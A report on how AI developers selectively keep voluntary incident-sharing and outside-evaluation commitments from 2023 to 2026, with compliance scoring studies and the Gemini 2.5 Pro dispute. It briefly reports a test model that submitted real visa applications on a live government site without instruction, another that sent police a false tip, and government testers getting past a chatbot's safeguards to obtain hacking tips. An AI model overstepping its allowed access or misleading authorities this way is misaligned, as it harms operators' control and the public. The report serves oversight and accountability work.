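# Selective compliance with voluntary AI incident-sharing and evaluation-access commitments

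## What was promised, and what partial compliance means

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier developers, have made a series of voluntary public promises about safety. Many of these commitments concern incident-sharing, which means telling governments, other developers or the public when an AI system has caused harm or broken out of its limits. Others concern evaluation access, which means letting people outside the company test a model and, in the more ambitious versions, examine how the company handles risk. Companies and governments have both kept these promises unevenly. Selective compliance means joining only some commitments, or keeping only some parts of a commitment.

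### Incidents and near-misses

An incident, broadly, is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or escapes or breaks the limits on it. In October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary guidance that uses a narrower term, "control incident". This is an event in which an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A control incident need not harm anyone outside the developer. If an attacker steers the agent, for example by planting instructions in a web page it reads, that is a different kind of event.

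Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a fairly clear example the same month. A model being tested was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the live site.

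The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, events that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A single strange event is easy to dismiss, but Hoefer argues that a large enough collection can show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. Evaluators learn what to test for, and insurers learn which precautions work. Courts can better distinguish a foreseeable failure from a new one, which is one reason a company's lawyers may be less willing than its engineers to report near-misses.

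### Three levels of access

Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong, while outside evaluation is meant to find problems earlier. It also provides a second opinion, because the developer is usually the main assessor of its own product. Those who ask for access are mostly government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI in the Commerce Department, and nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of frontier models. What they can learn depends heavily on how much access the company gives them.

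At the lowest level of access, an evaluator uses the same public app or API as customers. This requires no promise. Evaluators get this access too late to affect the release, and they learn nothing from it about versions the company keeps internal.

Pre-deployment access lets an outside body test a model before its public release, when the developer can in principle still fix any problems found or withhold the model. The usefulness of this testing depends heavily on how many days the testers have and which version of the model they receive.

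Employee-like access is roughly the access that the developer's own risk-assessment staff have, and an outside assessor who works inside the company on these terms is an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. This access is useful for learning about incidents as well as for assessing models. Anthropic's stray visa applications happened during the company's own testing, so an outsider given a week to probe a finished model would have had no particular reason to discover them.

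An evaluator's access to a developer's models is separate from its freedom to publish what it finds, and the public would learn little from an evaluator that had deep access but could not publish. A developer may hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's published report. Anthropic kept a limited redaction right when it gave METR access in October 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, the company cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to black out information in narrow categories fixed in advance.

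### The promises, 2023 to 2026

The series began at the White House on 21 July 2023 with eight commitments from seven companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out at the time, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, that the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market and that the announcement contained no enforcement terms. Other companies joined, and Apple's signature in July 2024 (White House, 2024) brought the total to sixteen.

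Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that several developers agreed to open their models to AISI before release at the international summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. At the Seoul summit six months later, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Gulf and Asia accepted a longer text, which is preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's page of the same title (2024) lists further signatories by February 2025. In summer 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but the code has law behind it, because companies may sign to show that they meet the EU's AI Act.

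The pace picked up in 2026. In June President Trump signed an order on government review of frontier models, which Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary collaboration with the companies. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review, but PPC Land reports that the signed version allows 30, after industry pushback. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as answering that his company "will do the same". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes what Amodei wanted such evaluators to be free to do.

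Two broader texts came out that autumn. Six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) on 29 September, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the Accord's layers of internal and external oversight. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (the Paris Call), signed by both governments and companies, followed on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives its terms in some detail.

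| Date | Promise | On incidents | On access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Share information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, per Davis Wright Tremaine | Adversarial testing by insiders and outsiders; rewards for people who report flaws |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley testing pledge | Not its subject | Pre-deployment testing by AISI, per Computer Weekly |
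| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | "Work toward information sharing", per AGORA | External adversarial testing; attention to independent evaluations "as appropriate" |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| June 2026 | US order on frontier model review | A clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, per PPC Land | Up to 30 days of government review |
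| 12 September 2026 | Embedded-evaluator pledges (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Evaluators free to report incidents, in Amodei's version, per Outlook India | Employee-like access |
| 29 September 2026 | The Accord | Internal teams and an outside assessor report to a board committee, per Business Standard | An external auditor or evaluator of the company's choice |
| 9 November 2026 | The Paris Call | Stronger early warning and notification of serious incidents, including loss of control, per ABC Color | Evaluation by qualified independent experts; non-sensitive results in a public repository |

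The commitments in the access column become firmer over the three years, moving from unspecified outside testers to named companies promising outsiders nearly the same access as their own staff. Those in the incident column change less. A company could have fully kept the 2023 and 2024 promises on information sharing without ever reporting a particular event, since both texts refer to sharing in general and don't specify what must be reported, to whom, or how fast.

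### What the Seoul text says about transparency

The Seoul commitments contain the most explicit statement of what a company may withhold. Under paragraph VII, signatories "will" provide public transparency on how they carry out their commitments on risk assessments, thresholds for intolerable risk, safeguards, and internal governance. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Signatories "should still" share what they cannot publish, in more detail, with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

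The commercial exception lets a company withhold sensitive information only if disclosure would harm the company more than it would benefit society. That is a fairly demanding standard on paper, but the text names nobody except the company to apply it, and the company knows how disclosure would hurt it and has little reason to estimate society's benefit generously. The fallback is weaker still, because it says "should" instead of "will", and "as appropriate" lets the company decide when a government needs to know. The definition of frontier AI also limits the commitments to models that match or exceed the most advanced in existence, so a signatory that falls behind its rivals could argue that they no longer apply to its products.

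The exception is still reasonable, because some safety information would help attackers, and a promise without any exception would probably have attracted fewer than sixteen signatures. But when information is missing, an outsider can't tell which exception the company used or whether it did the weighing.

### Four ways to comply selectively

A developer can, first, decline to sign. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists Google and Meta among the Accord's signatories, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither company had signed the Paris Call when it was announced, nor had the US or Chinese governments. A company that does not sign breaks no promise, so its selectivity is visible only when one compares the commitments it has signed with those it has not.

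A company can also sign only part of a text. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI signed the EU code's chapter on safety and security but not its chapters on transparency and copyright.

Most people who call voluntary commitments worthless are thinking of companies that sign and then don't deliver. According to Computer Weekly, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing had not yet given AISI access. Even in this case, whether the companies broke a commitment depends on exactly what they had agreed to, which is disputed.

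Last, a company can deliver something narrower than it promised. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a mild and arguable example. Anthropic pledged employee-like access, and Punto Informatico reports that six METR staff received it within five weeks, with user data, legal matters and model architecture excluded. That falls short of access to everything an employee somewhere in the company can see, but it may not fall short of the pledge if the company's own risk assessors also work without those materials.

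The vaguer the promise, the harder it is to tell these cases apart. Nobody can show that a company failed to "work toward" something.

### Why partial participation is to be expected

In June 2024, less than two weeks after the Seoul summit, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the limits of voluntary disclosure. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes their view that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight, hold a lot of non-public information about risk, and have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments. The signatories' inside knowledge of the companies gives the letter some weight, but they argued from incentives and did not measure how much the companies had withheld.

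The argument holds even if every company acts in good faith. A company that reports an incident has to fund the investigation and faces embarrassment and legal exposure. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer observes that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. Most of the benefit goes to rival developers who can fix the same flaw, to evaluators, and to people who never suffer the accident, so each company would prefer to read the others' reports without filing its own.

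A simple inequality captures the decision. A company that looks only to its own interest discloses when

g + pF > c

where g is its own gain from disclosing, p is the chance that silence is found out, F is the penalty for silence and c is the cost of disclosing. The product pF is the expected penalty, the price of silence weighted by how likely the company is to pay it. The numbers below are invented and the units arbitrary; only the comparisons matter.

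| Situation | g + pF | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, F = 20, p = 0.1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | Silence |
| Better detection: p = 0.3 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 5 | Disclosure |
| Safe harbour, with p back at 0.1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 | Disclosure |

A safe harbour is a legal protection for those who report in good faith, such as confidentiality or a waived penalty. In this example, it encourages disclosure by lowering the cost of disclosing, while monitoring does so by making silence riskier. With the original cost of 5, the company switches to disclosure once p passes (c − g)/F, which is 4/20, or 0.2. The safe harbour lowers that threshold to 1/20, or 0.05, so it takes far less monitoring to get the company to disclose.

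The inequality leaves out the benefit to everyone else. Suppose the report in the first row would be worth 10 to other people. Disclosing it would then produce a total benefit of 11 and a loss of 5, but the company would still withhold it.

Several of the arrangements already described affect p or F. Embedded evaluators raise p, because someone not employed by the company might notice a breach. The confidential whistleblower channels that governments plan under the Paris Call, according to ABC Color, would also raise p. The broad confidentiality agreements that employees complained of in 2024 lower it. A voluntary promise can carry a penalty, F, even without enforcement terms. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a company that breaks a public commitment could face action by the US Federal Trade Commission, which has in the past treated some broken promises as deceptive practices. Signing a clear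 promise therefore raises the signatory's own F, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend a vague promise or none at all.

The inequality treats each incident as a one-off, but reputation builds up over years. If a company is caught hiding one incident, nobody may believe its next safety report, which makes the true F larger than any fine. But reputation can also discourage candour, since the developer that reports the most incidents may look the most accident-prone, and both Anthropic and OpenAI spent the autumn of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public.

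It also covers only the downsides for the company, and some disclosures would hurt other people. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything partly because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. OpenAI made a similar point about confidentiality in its reply to the 2024 letter. Where the concern about harm is sound, a private report to a government or an evaluator may provide most of the benefit with less risk. But a company can give the same reasons for withholding embarrassing information as for protecting a security secret.

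Incident-sharing commitments also assume that the company knows what happened. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company did not detect this until late September, and it told the department in early October. Until it detected the tip, it could not decide whether to disclose it. A developer that expects disclosure to harm it has some reason not to look very hard for incidents.

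Disclosure can also be partial. A company can report an incident but leave out how long it went unnoticed, or let evaluators in but withhold some files. Each further detail adds to c, often with little effect on g, so a company that weighs the two will tend to disclose only in part.

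## The 2023 White House commitments, scored for sixteen companies

The White House commitments of 2023 are the oldest in the series, and researchers have since scored every signatory on them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, took what the sixteen companies had published by 31 December 2024 and checked it against each promise. OpenAI came out highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. (The abstract of the full paper rounds this to 53%, and the abstract of the shorter conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%, but the results in both versions have 53.3%, which matches the point totals: 256 out of a possible 480.)

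That average doesn't show that companies kept about half of their promises. The reasons lie mostly in how the scores were built.

### How the authors built a score

The text the companies signed does not define what counts as keeping any of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues therefore turned it into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. A company gets one point for an indicator if its own published documents show that it did what the phrase describes, and zero otherwise. Its overall score is its points divided by 30.

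The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They began with the obvious documents, such as technical reports, safety policies and model cards (short fact sheets published with a model), and then used an AI search tool to look for others. They scored each company on its flagship model. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

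The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The paper calls this substantial, but two people guessing at random would agree about half the time when the answers are yes or no and about half of them are yes. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, and they refined their criteria as disagreements came up.

Google's score on information sharing shows the method at work. The commitment has four indicators:

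| Indicator | What earns the point | What Google had published | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with other companies | Non-public safety information, outside commercial partnerships | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum | 1 |
| Sharing with government | Non-public safety information, through a sustained channel | Conferences and other meetings, without saying whether officials learned anything non-public | 0 |
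| Joining a forum | A body that develops standards for frontier AI safety | Membership of the Forum and of a US government consortium | 1 |
| A forum that shares information on risks | Restricted membership, and limits on what members do with the information | Membership of the Forum | 1 |

Google gets three of four points (75%), which count towards its overall score of 23 points (76.7%). It earned all three through its membership of the Frontier Model Forum alone, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The consortium is a large group convened by the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. All sixteen companies had joined it, so they all got the point for joining a forum.

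Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their new models before and after release. This evaluation access is valuable, but it doesn't show that either company ever told the government about an incident. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company reported any particular event.

### Where the points went

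| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (adversarial testing by staff and outsiders) | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
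| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

Because every indicator has equal weight, public reporting counts three and a half times as much as third-party reporting in a company's overall score. If the eight commitments had equal weight instead, the average would fall to 49%.

Within public reporting, all sixteen companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations that covered severe risks such as weapons or child safety, and only five published results of adversarial testing. The incentives are the same as for incident reports, since describing a model's abilities also advertises it, while listing the ways testers broke it mostly helps other people.

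Eight companies earned the point for external red-teaming. Four of them (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) earned it by taking part in a single public event, the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM hired an outside firm to attack its model but did not earn the point, because it had not described how the firm worked. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for testing across all the risks listed in the commitments.

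The lowest average score is for securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. This is arguably the commitment with the most at stake, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. The paper gives the average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, and the difference comes from how it scores Palantir. The detailed tables give Palantir all three points by default, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models, which leaves ten companies at zero and an average of 22.9%. The introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies at zero, which matches the 17% average.

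The 34% average for third-party reporting probably understates compliance. The companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored these two options as separate indicators, so a company that chose only one gets 50%. Google, for example, extended its existing programme to cover attacks on generative AI, but lost a point for not also starting a new one. If either option were enough, eight companies would have kept the promise in full and the average would be 50%. The other eight would still score zero, a poor result for a promise that costs little and works only if outsiders know about it.

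### Early signatories and Forum members

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 average 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September average 44.6%. Apple signed in July 2024, only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (the four founders, plus Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024) average 74.4%, and the other ten companies average 40.7%. Every member scores higher than every non-member.

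These two findings are nearly the same, because all six Forum members signed in July 2023 and Inflection was the only other company that did. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the average of the September group, so there is little sign that signing early made a difference by itself. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, and the authors suspect that the early signatories' businesses fit the commitments better.

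Forum membership also earns points directly, as Google's example shows, so the comparison is slightly circular. But removing the two indicators that depend most on membership only narrows the gap between members and non-members from about 34 percentage points to about 30. The gap more likely exists because the Forum's members are large developers of frontier models, with staff to write safety documents and customers and governments who ask for them. Much of the text of the commitments describes problems that companies such as Adobe or Salesforce barely have.

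### From score to conduct

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof of compliance. They acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it and scored zero on most of them. They judged it fair to score companies on public documents anyway, because the promises were public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

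Relying on public documents is a serious limitation when scoring how companies share information with government. If Google or Microsoft had privately warned officials about a dangerous capability, the documents would not show it and the company's score would still be zero. The 12.5% average on this indicator (two companies out of sixteen) is the share of companies that had announced an arrangement with the government, and it doesn't measure how much the government learned.

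Companies also have a decent excuse for saying little about how they guard their weights, since a detailed description could help a thief. The paper accepts this but points out that some companies had publicly described each of the three protections. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and that disclosure alone seems unlikely to help an attacker.

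The scores can also overstate what companies did. Amazon, Google and Meta got points for sharing information with other companies because they belong to a forum that exists to facilitate this. A member would have earned these points even if it shared nothing, and the paper presents no evidence that any of the three passed on a specific warning.

Some of the promises do not apply to every company. Eight of the sixteen had no flagship model that produces images or audio, yet the paper gave each of them all four points for marking such content. It also gave Palantir, which it scored on a product rather than a model of its own, all three points for weight security. Together, that makes 35 points for things the companies had no occasion to do, and leaving those cases out would lower the average to just under 50%. The paper was inconsistent, however, because it also scored Scale AI on a product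 but gave it zero for weight security. It concludes that future commitments should name the kind of company each promise is for.

Some judgements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI lost a point for not describing its model's limitations comprehensively, while Google earned that point with a short section at the end of a technical report. Amazon got zero for external red-teaming, with a note that no relevant evidence was found, but the note on another indicator says that Amazon reported using it. One point is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is exactly OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, so the order at the top means very little. The gap between a company in the seventies and one in the thirties is about a dozen points, too large for a few disputed judgements to close.

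Companies also graded themselves more generously. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and required something more for information sharing. Salesforce took credit for its bug bounty programme without saying whether it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic more usefully published a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about them. Wang and colleagues suggest that future agreements require a report like this from every signatory, perhaps six months after signing.

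### Whether the promise changed anything

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had any effect, because a company may have promised what it was already doing. Measuring an effect would require knowing what the signatories did before July 2023, or what similar companies that didn't sign did afterwards, and the study makes neither comparison. Its automated search looked for actions from the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first signatures, and some of the evidence is older still. Meta earned two points, for a climate research partnership and a course curriculum, from documents dated 2022. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a 2019 source. These actions can fairly count as evidence that a company's conduct matches its promise, but they can't be results of the promise.

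The companies' own account from the first anniversary is an earlier, less formal source. In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, for *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Six answered, and Inflection, whose founder had left for Microsoft, declined to comment. All six said they used both internal and external testers to probe their models for flaws. Anthropic gave the most specific examples of outside access: the UK's AISI had tested Claude 3.5 before release, and METR had made an "initial exploration" of the model's ability to act on its own. The magazine rated this commitment "Good", although one outside reviewer, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted independent researchers to get broader access.

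The replies on information sharing had less substance. Companies listed the bodies they had joined, including the Frontier Model Forum, the government consortium and a UN advisory group, along with academic collaborations and contributions to published guidance. The magazine concluded that more work was needed and that it couldn't tell how much of the effort was window dressing. The Forum is the most plausible example of a real effect of the commitments, since its four founders set it up after signing a promise to establish or join such a body. But they founded it within the same month, so they may well have been planning it already.

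The replies also show what Wang and colleagues missed by using only the companies' own publications. Microsoft told the magazine that it had worked with outside evaluators from NewsGuard on the risk of abusive deepfakes in its image generator. Wang and colleagues later gave Microsoft no point for external red-teaming because its documents did not make clear whether outside experts had tested its models. Both accounts can be true, since the score was for Phi-4, a language model, and NewsGuard had worked on the image generator.

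Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who reviewed the replies for the magazine, said it was unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have taken the same measures anyway. According to the scoring paper, which he later co-wrote, its findings largely agree with the magazine's. Because he was involved in both, this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two unconnected groups. His doubt still applies, because the paper measures compliance in much more detail but also lacks a comparison that could show whether the commitments caused the companies' actions.

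### Outside checks in the companies' safety frameworks

At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. These frameworks also make it possible to test how much a company is willing to promise when it drafts the text itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. Stelling, Murray and their colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They borrowed their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low marks are unsurprising and can't be compared directly with the White House scores.

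Scores for outside checks are low. Only Anthropic and OpenAI describe a substantive process for having outsiders verify that their security is good enough, and each gets 25%. For safeguards against misuse, OpenAI and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, also get 25% each, and both decide for themselves whether any outsider checks. Anthropic gets 10% on safeguards for saying it will ask for outside input. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

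All twelve companies score zero on a commitment not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. A firm commitment would limit the use of redaction rights, and without one an evaluator has to rely on whatever contract it can negotiate. The scores apply to particular versions of documents that companies keep revising. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Anthropic's later terms with METR, under which it cannot forbid publication, partly make up for the missing commitment at that company.

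The ranking of companies is much the same as in the White House study. Of the eight companies in both studies, OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places each time, followed by the other four Forum members, then Nvidia, then Cohere. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, partly to avoid favoring companies that publish a lot. The similar ranking therefore makes it less likely that the White House results merely reflect who publishes most, though both studies measure only what companies write down.

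A company can fail to do what it has committed to in writing. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Outsiders could spot this lapse because model cards are public. If xAI had promised to send the same results privately to a government, only the company and the officials would have known whether they arrived.

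## Access for government testers before a model is released

The best-known promise to let a government test models before release comes from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, but people still disagree about whether the companies made that promise.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told an audience at London Tech Week that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). On 2 November, in his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their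 models".

The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. Britain issued the statement as chair of the session, and it lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) as participants. All of them "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests, and that governments have a growing role in seeing that outsiders also evaluate models before and after deployment. The statement does not commit any company to give a model to anyone. The governments' role also covers only models "developed within their countries", which for most of the listed companies means the United States.

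The UK government's press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, includes statements from two of the chief executives. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was "excited" about the new institute, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned giving it access to a model.

Still, others besides Sunak thought the companies had agreed to something. In May 2024 the chair of AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote of "the testing agreement at Bletchley" in the institute's *Fourth progress report*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, went further in *Safety first?*, about half a year after the summit. It described a voluntary commitment, secured before the summit, by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give AISI pre-release access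 to their latest models.

These accounts differ on which companies made the promise. In June, Sunak named three companies, not including Microsoft. The Ada Lovelace Institute named four, not including Meta, while AISI's chair named Meta among the companies that had agreed at Bletchley "to collaborate on safety evaluations". These differences would be surprising if there were a single written agreement. Most likely, several companies told British officials in conversation that AISI could test their models, but nobody settled which models, how early or for how long. If so, a company that later held back would have disappointed the officials without breaking any term an outsider could identify.

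### The reasons companies gave in 2024

Politico reported in April 2024, citing four people close to the matter, that Google DeepMind was the only one of the four major developers to have given AISI access before release. The sources said that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models that AISI had not tested. Anthropic had released its latest models in March without a pre-release test by AISI.

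Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that the company was working with AISI on how it might be done. It is difficult because a developer has to give outsiders secure access to a model that is still changing, in the short time between finishing it and launching it, and the outsiders have to be ready to test it. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers by that May; eleven months earlier, when its chair joined the government, the responsible department employed one AI researcher.

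Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected instead that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and said Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. More experience with testing would not remove this problem, because it grows with the number of governments that want to test. The Bletchley statement arguably supports him, since it gave each government a role in testing the models developed in its own country.

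In these replies, neither man denied that his company had made a promise. This is weak evidence that there was one, because a company still negotiating with British officials would have had good reasons not to contradict their prime minister in a newspaper.

AISI's chair gave a more favorable account, reporting "real engagement" from the leading companies and saying that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment. Testing one model is consistent with Politico's report, though, and the test results AISI published that month came from models that were already publicly available. Anthropic's practical difficulties were over by July, when it told MIT Technology Review that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 before release.

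### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next dispute was about Google DeepMind, the only developer that Politico had reported as cooperating. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no safety documentation. The dates below come from TIME, which saw the parliamentarians' letter before publication, the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, and Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. PauseAI is an activist group that campaigns against the rapid development of AI.

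| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model as "experimental" |
| 3 April | 9 | A Google product head tells TechCrunch that the model has no safety report because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | 15 | Google does not answer Fortune's direct questions about AISI's involvement |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a model card with a brief section on safety |
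| 28 April | 34 | Google adds a 17-page document that mentions "third-party external testers" without naming them |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | 157 | PauseAI publishes the letter; Google tells TIME when AISI received the model |

Sixty UK parliamentarians from several parties signed the letter, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" the commitments it had signed at Seoul. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the governments and other outsiders who test each model and give the dates of their tests.

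Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Its spokesperson said that "as part of our development process" its models went through rigorous checks by AISI and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". When TIME asked, the company said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after 25 March, although most readers would take the spokesperson's statement to mean that AISI had tested the model before release. The company also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

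Google explained the late documents by saying that an experimental release lets it collect feedback from a limited rollout, and that the model card comes with the production launch. But within days Google had offered the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people. As PauseAI (2025) wrote in the letter, calling a publicly accessible model experimental doesn't remove the company's obligations. Fortune (2025) had already pointed out in April that the White House commitments included publishing reports on major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of its competitors by "meaningful margins", which makes it hard to argue that the pledge didn't cover this model.

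The company said it had run its own safety tests before the release. If so, the delay in publishing the results did limited damage by itself. It would have been much worse if nobody had run the tests, and for three weeks outsiders could not tell which was true.

In background notes to the letter, PauseAI accused Google of breaking only the spirit of the first Seoul commitment, which covers risk assessment before deployment, but of explicitly violating the eighth. The first calls for outside evaluators "as appropriate", so Google could give AISI the model late, or never, and still claim to have kept it. The eighth commits companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in the process. For five months, Google did not explain this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when reporters asked. Google could argue that the eighth commitment sets no deadline and concerns its process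 in general, not each model. That reading is possible, but under it the commitment would require very little.

In his announcement at Bletchley, Sunak spoke of testing models before their release. Google clearly failed to meet that standard, but it could say that it never signed anything with those words in it.

Other companies did much the same as Google. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as for Gemini's first model card. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and Nolan describes Meta's model card for Llama 4 as about as thin as Google's. PauseAI's UK director told TIME that the group had chosen Google partly because DeepMind is based in London.

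### AISI's access since 2025

While Google was defending itself, OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the government testers. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw this partly as an attempt to keep strict rules away. That may be true, but both companies did give AISI's researchers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Such access helps testers find weaknesses that an ordinary user would probably miss. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before and some after release, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025).

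Companies also benefit from giving testers access. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's attack team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the flaw and reports back. The developer gets skilled security work for free, and the institute doesn't publish much of it. In the earlier inequality, the company's own gain from this kind of openness is fairly large, which helps explain why access grew without a law requiring it.

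In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it publicly, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. Security experts cited AISI's results widely, probably because outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims by using the model themselves.

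Two years earlier Anthropic had called such testing very difficult to implement. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. They can test how a finished model behaves under attack, but they have to rely on the developer's account of its training.

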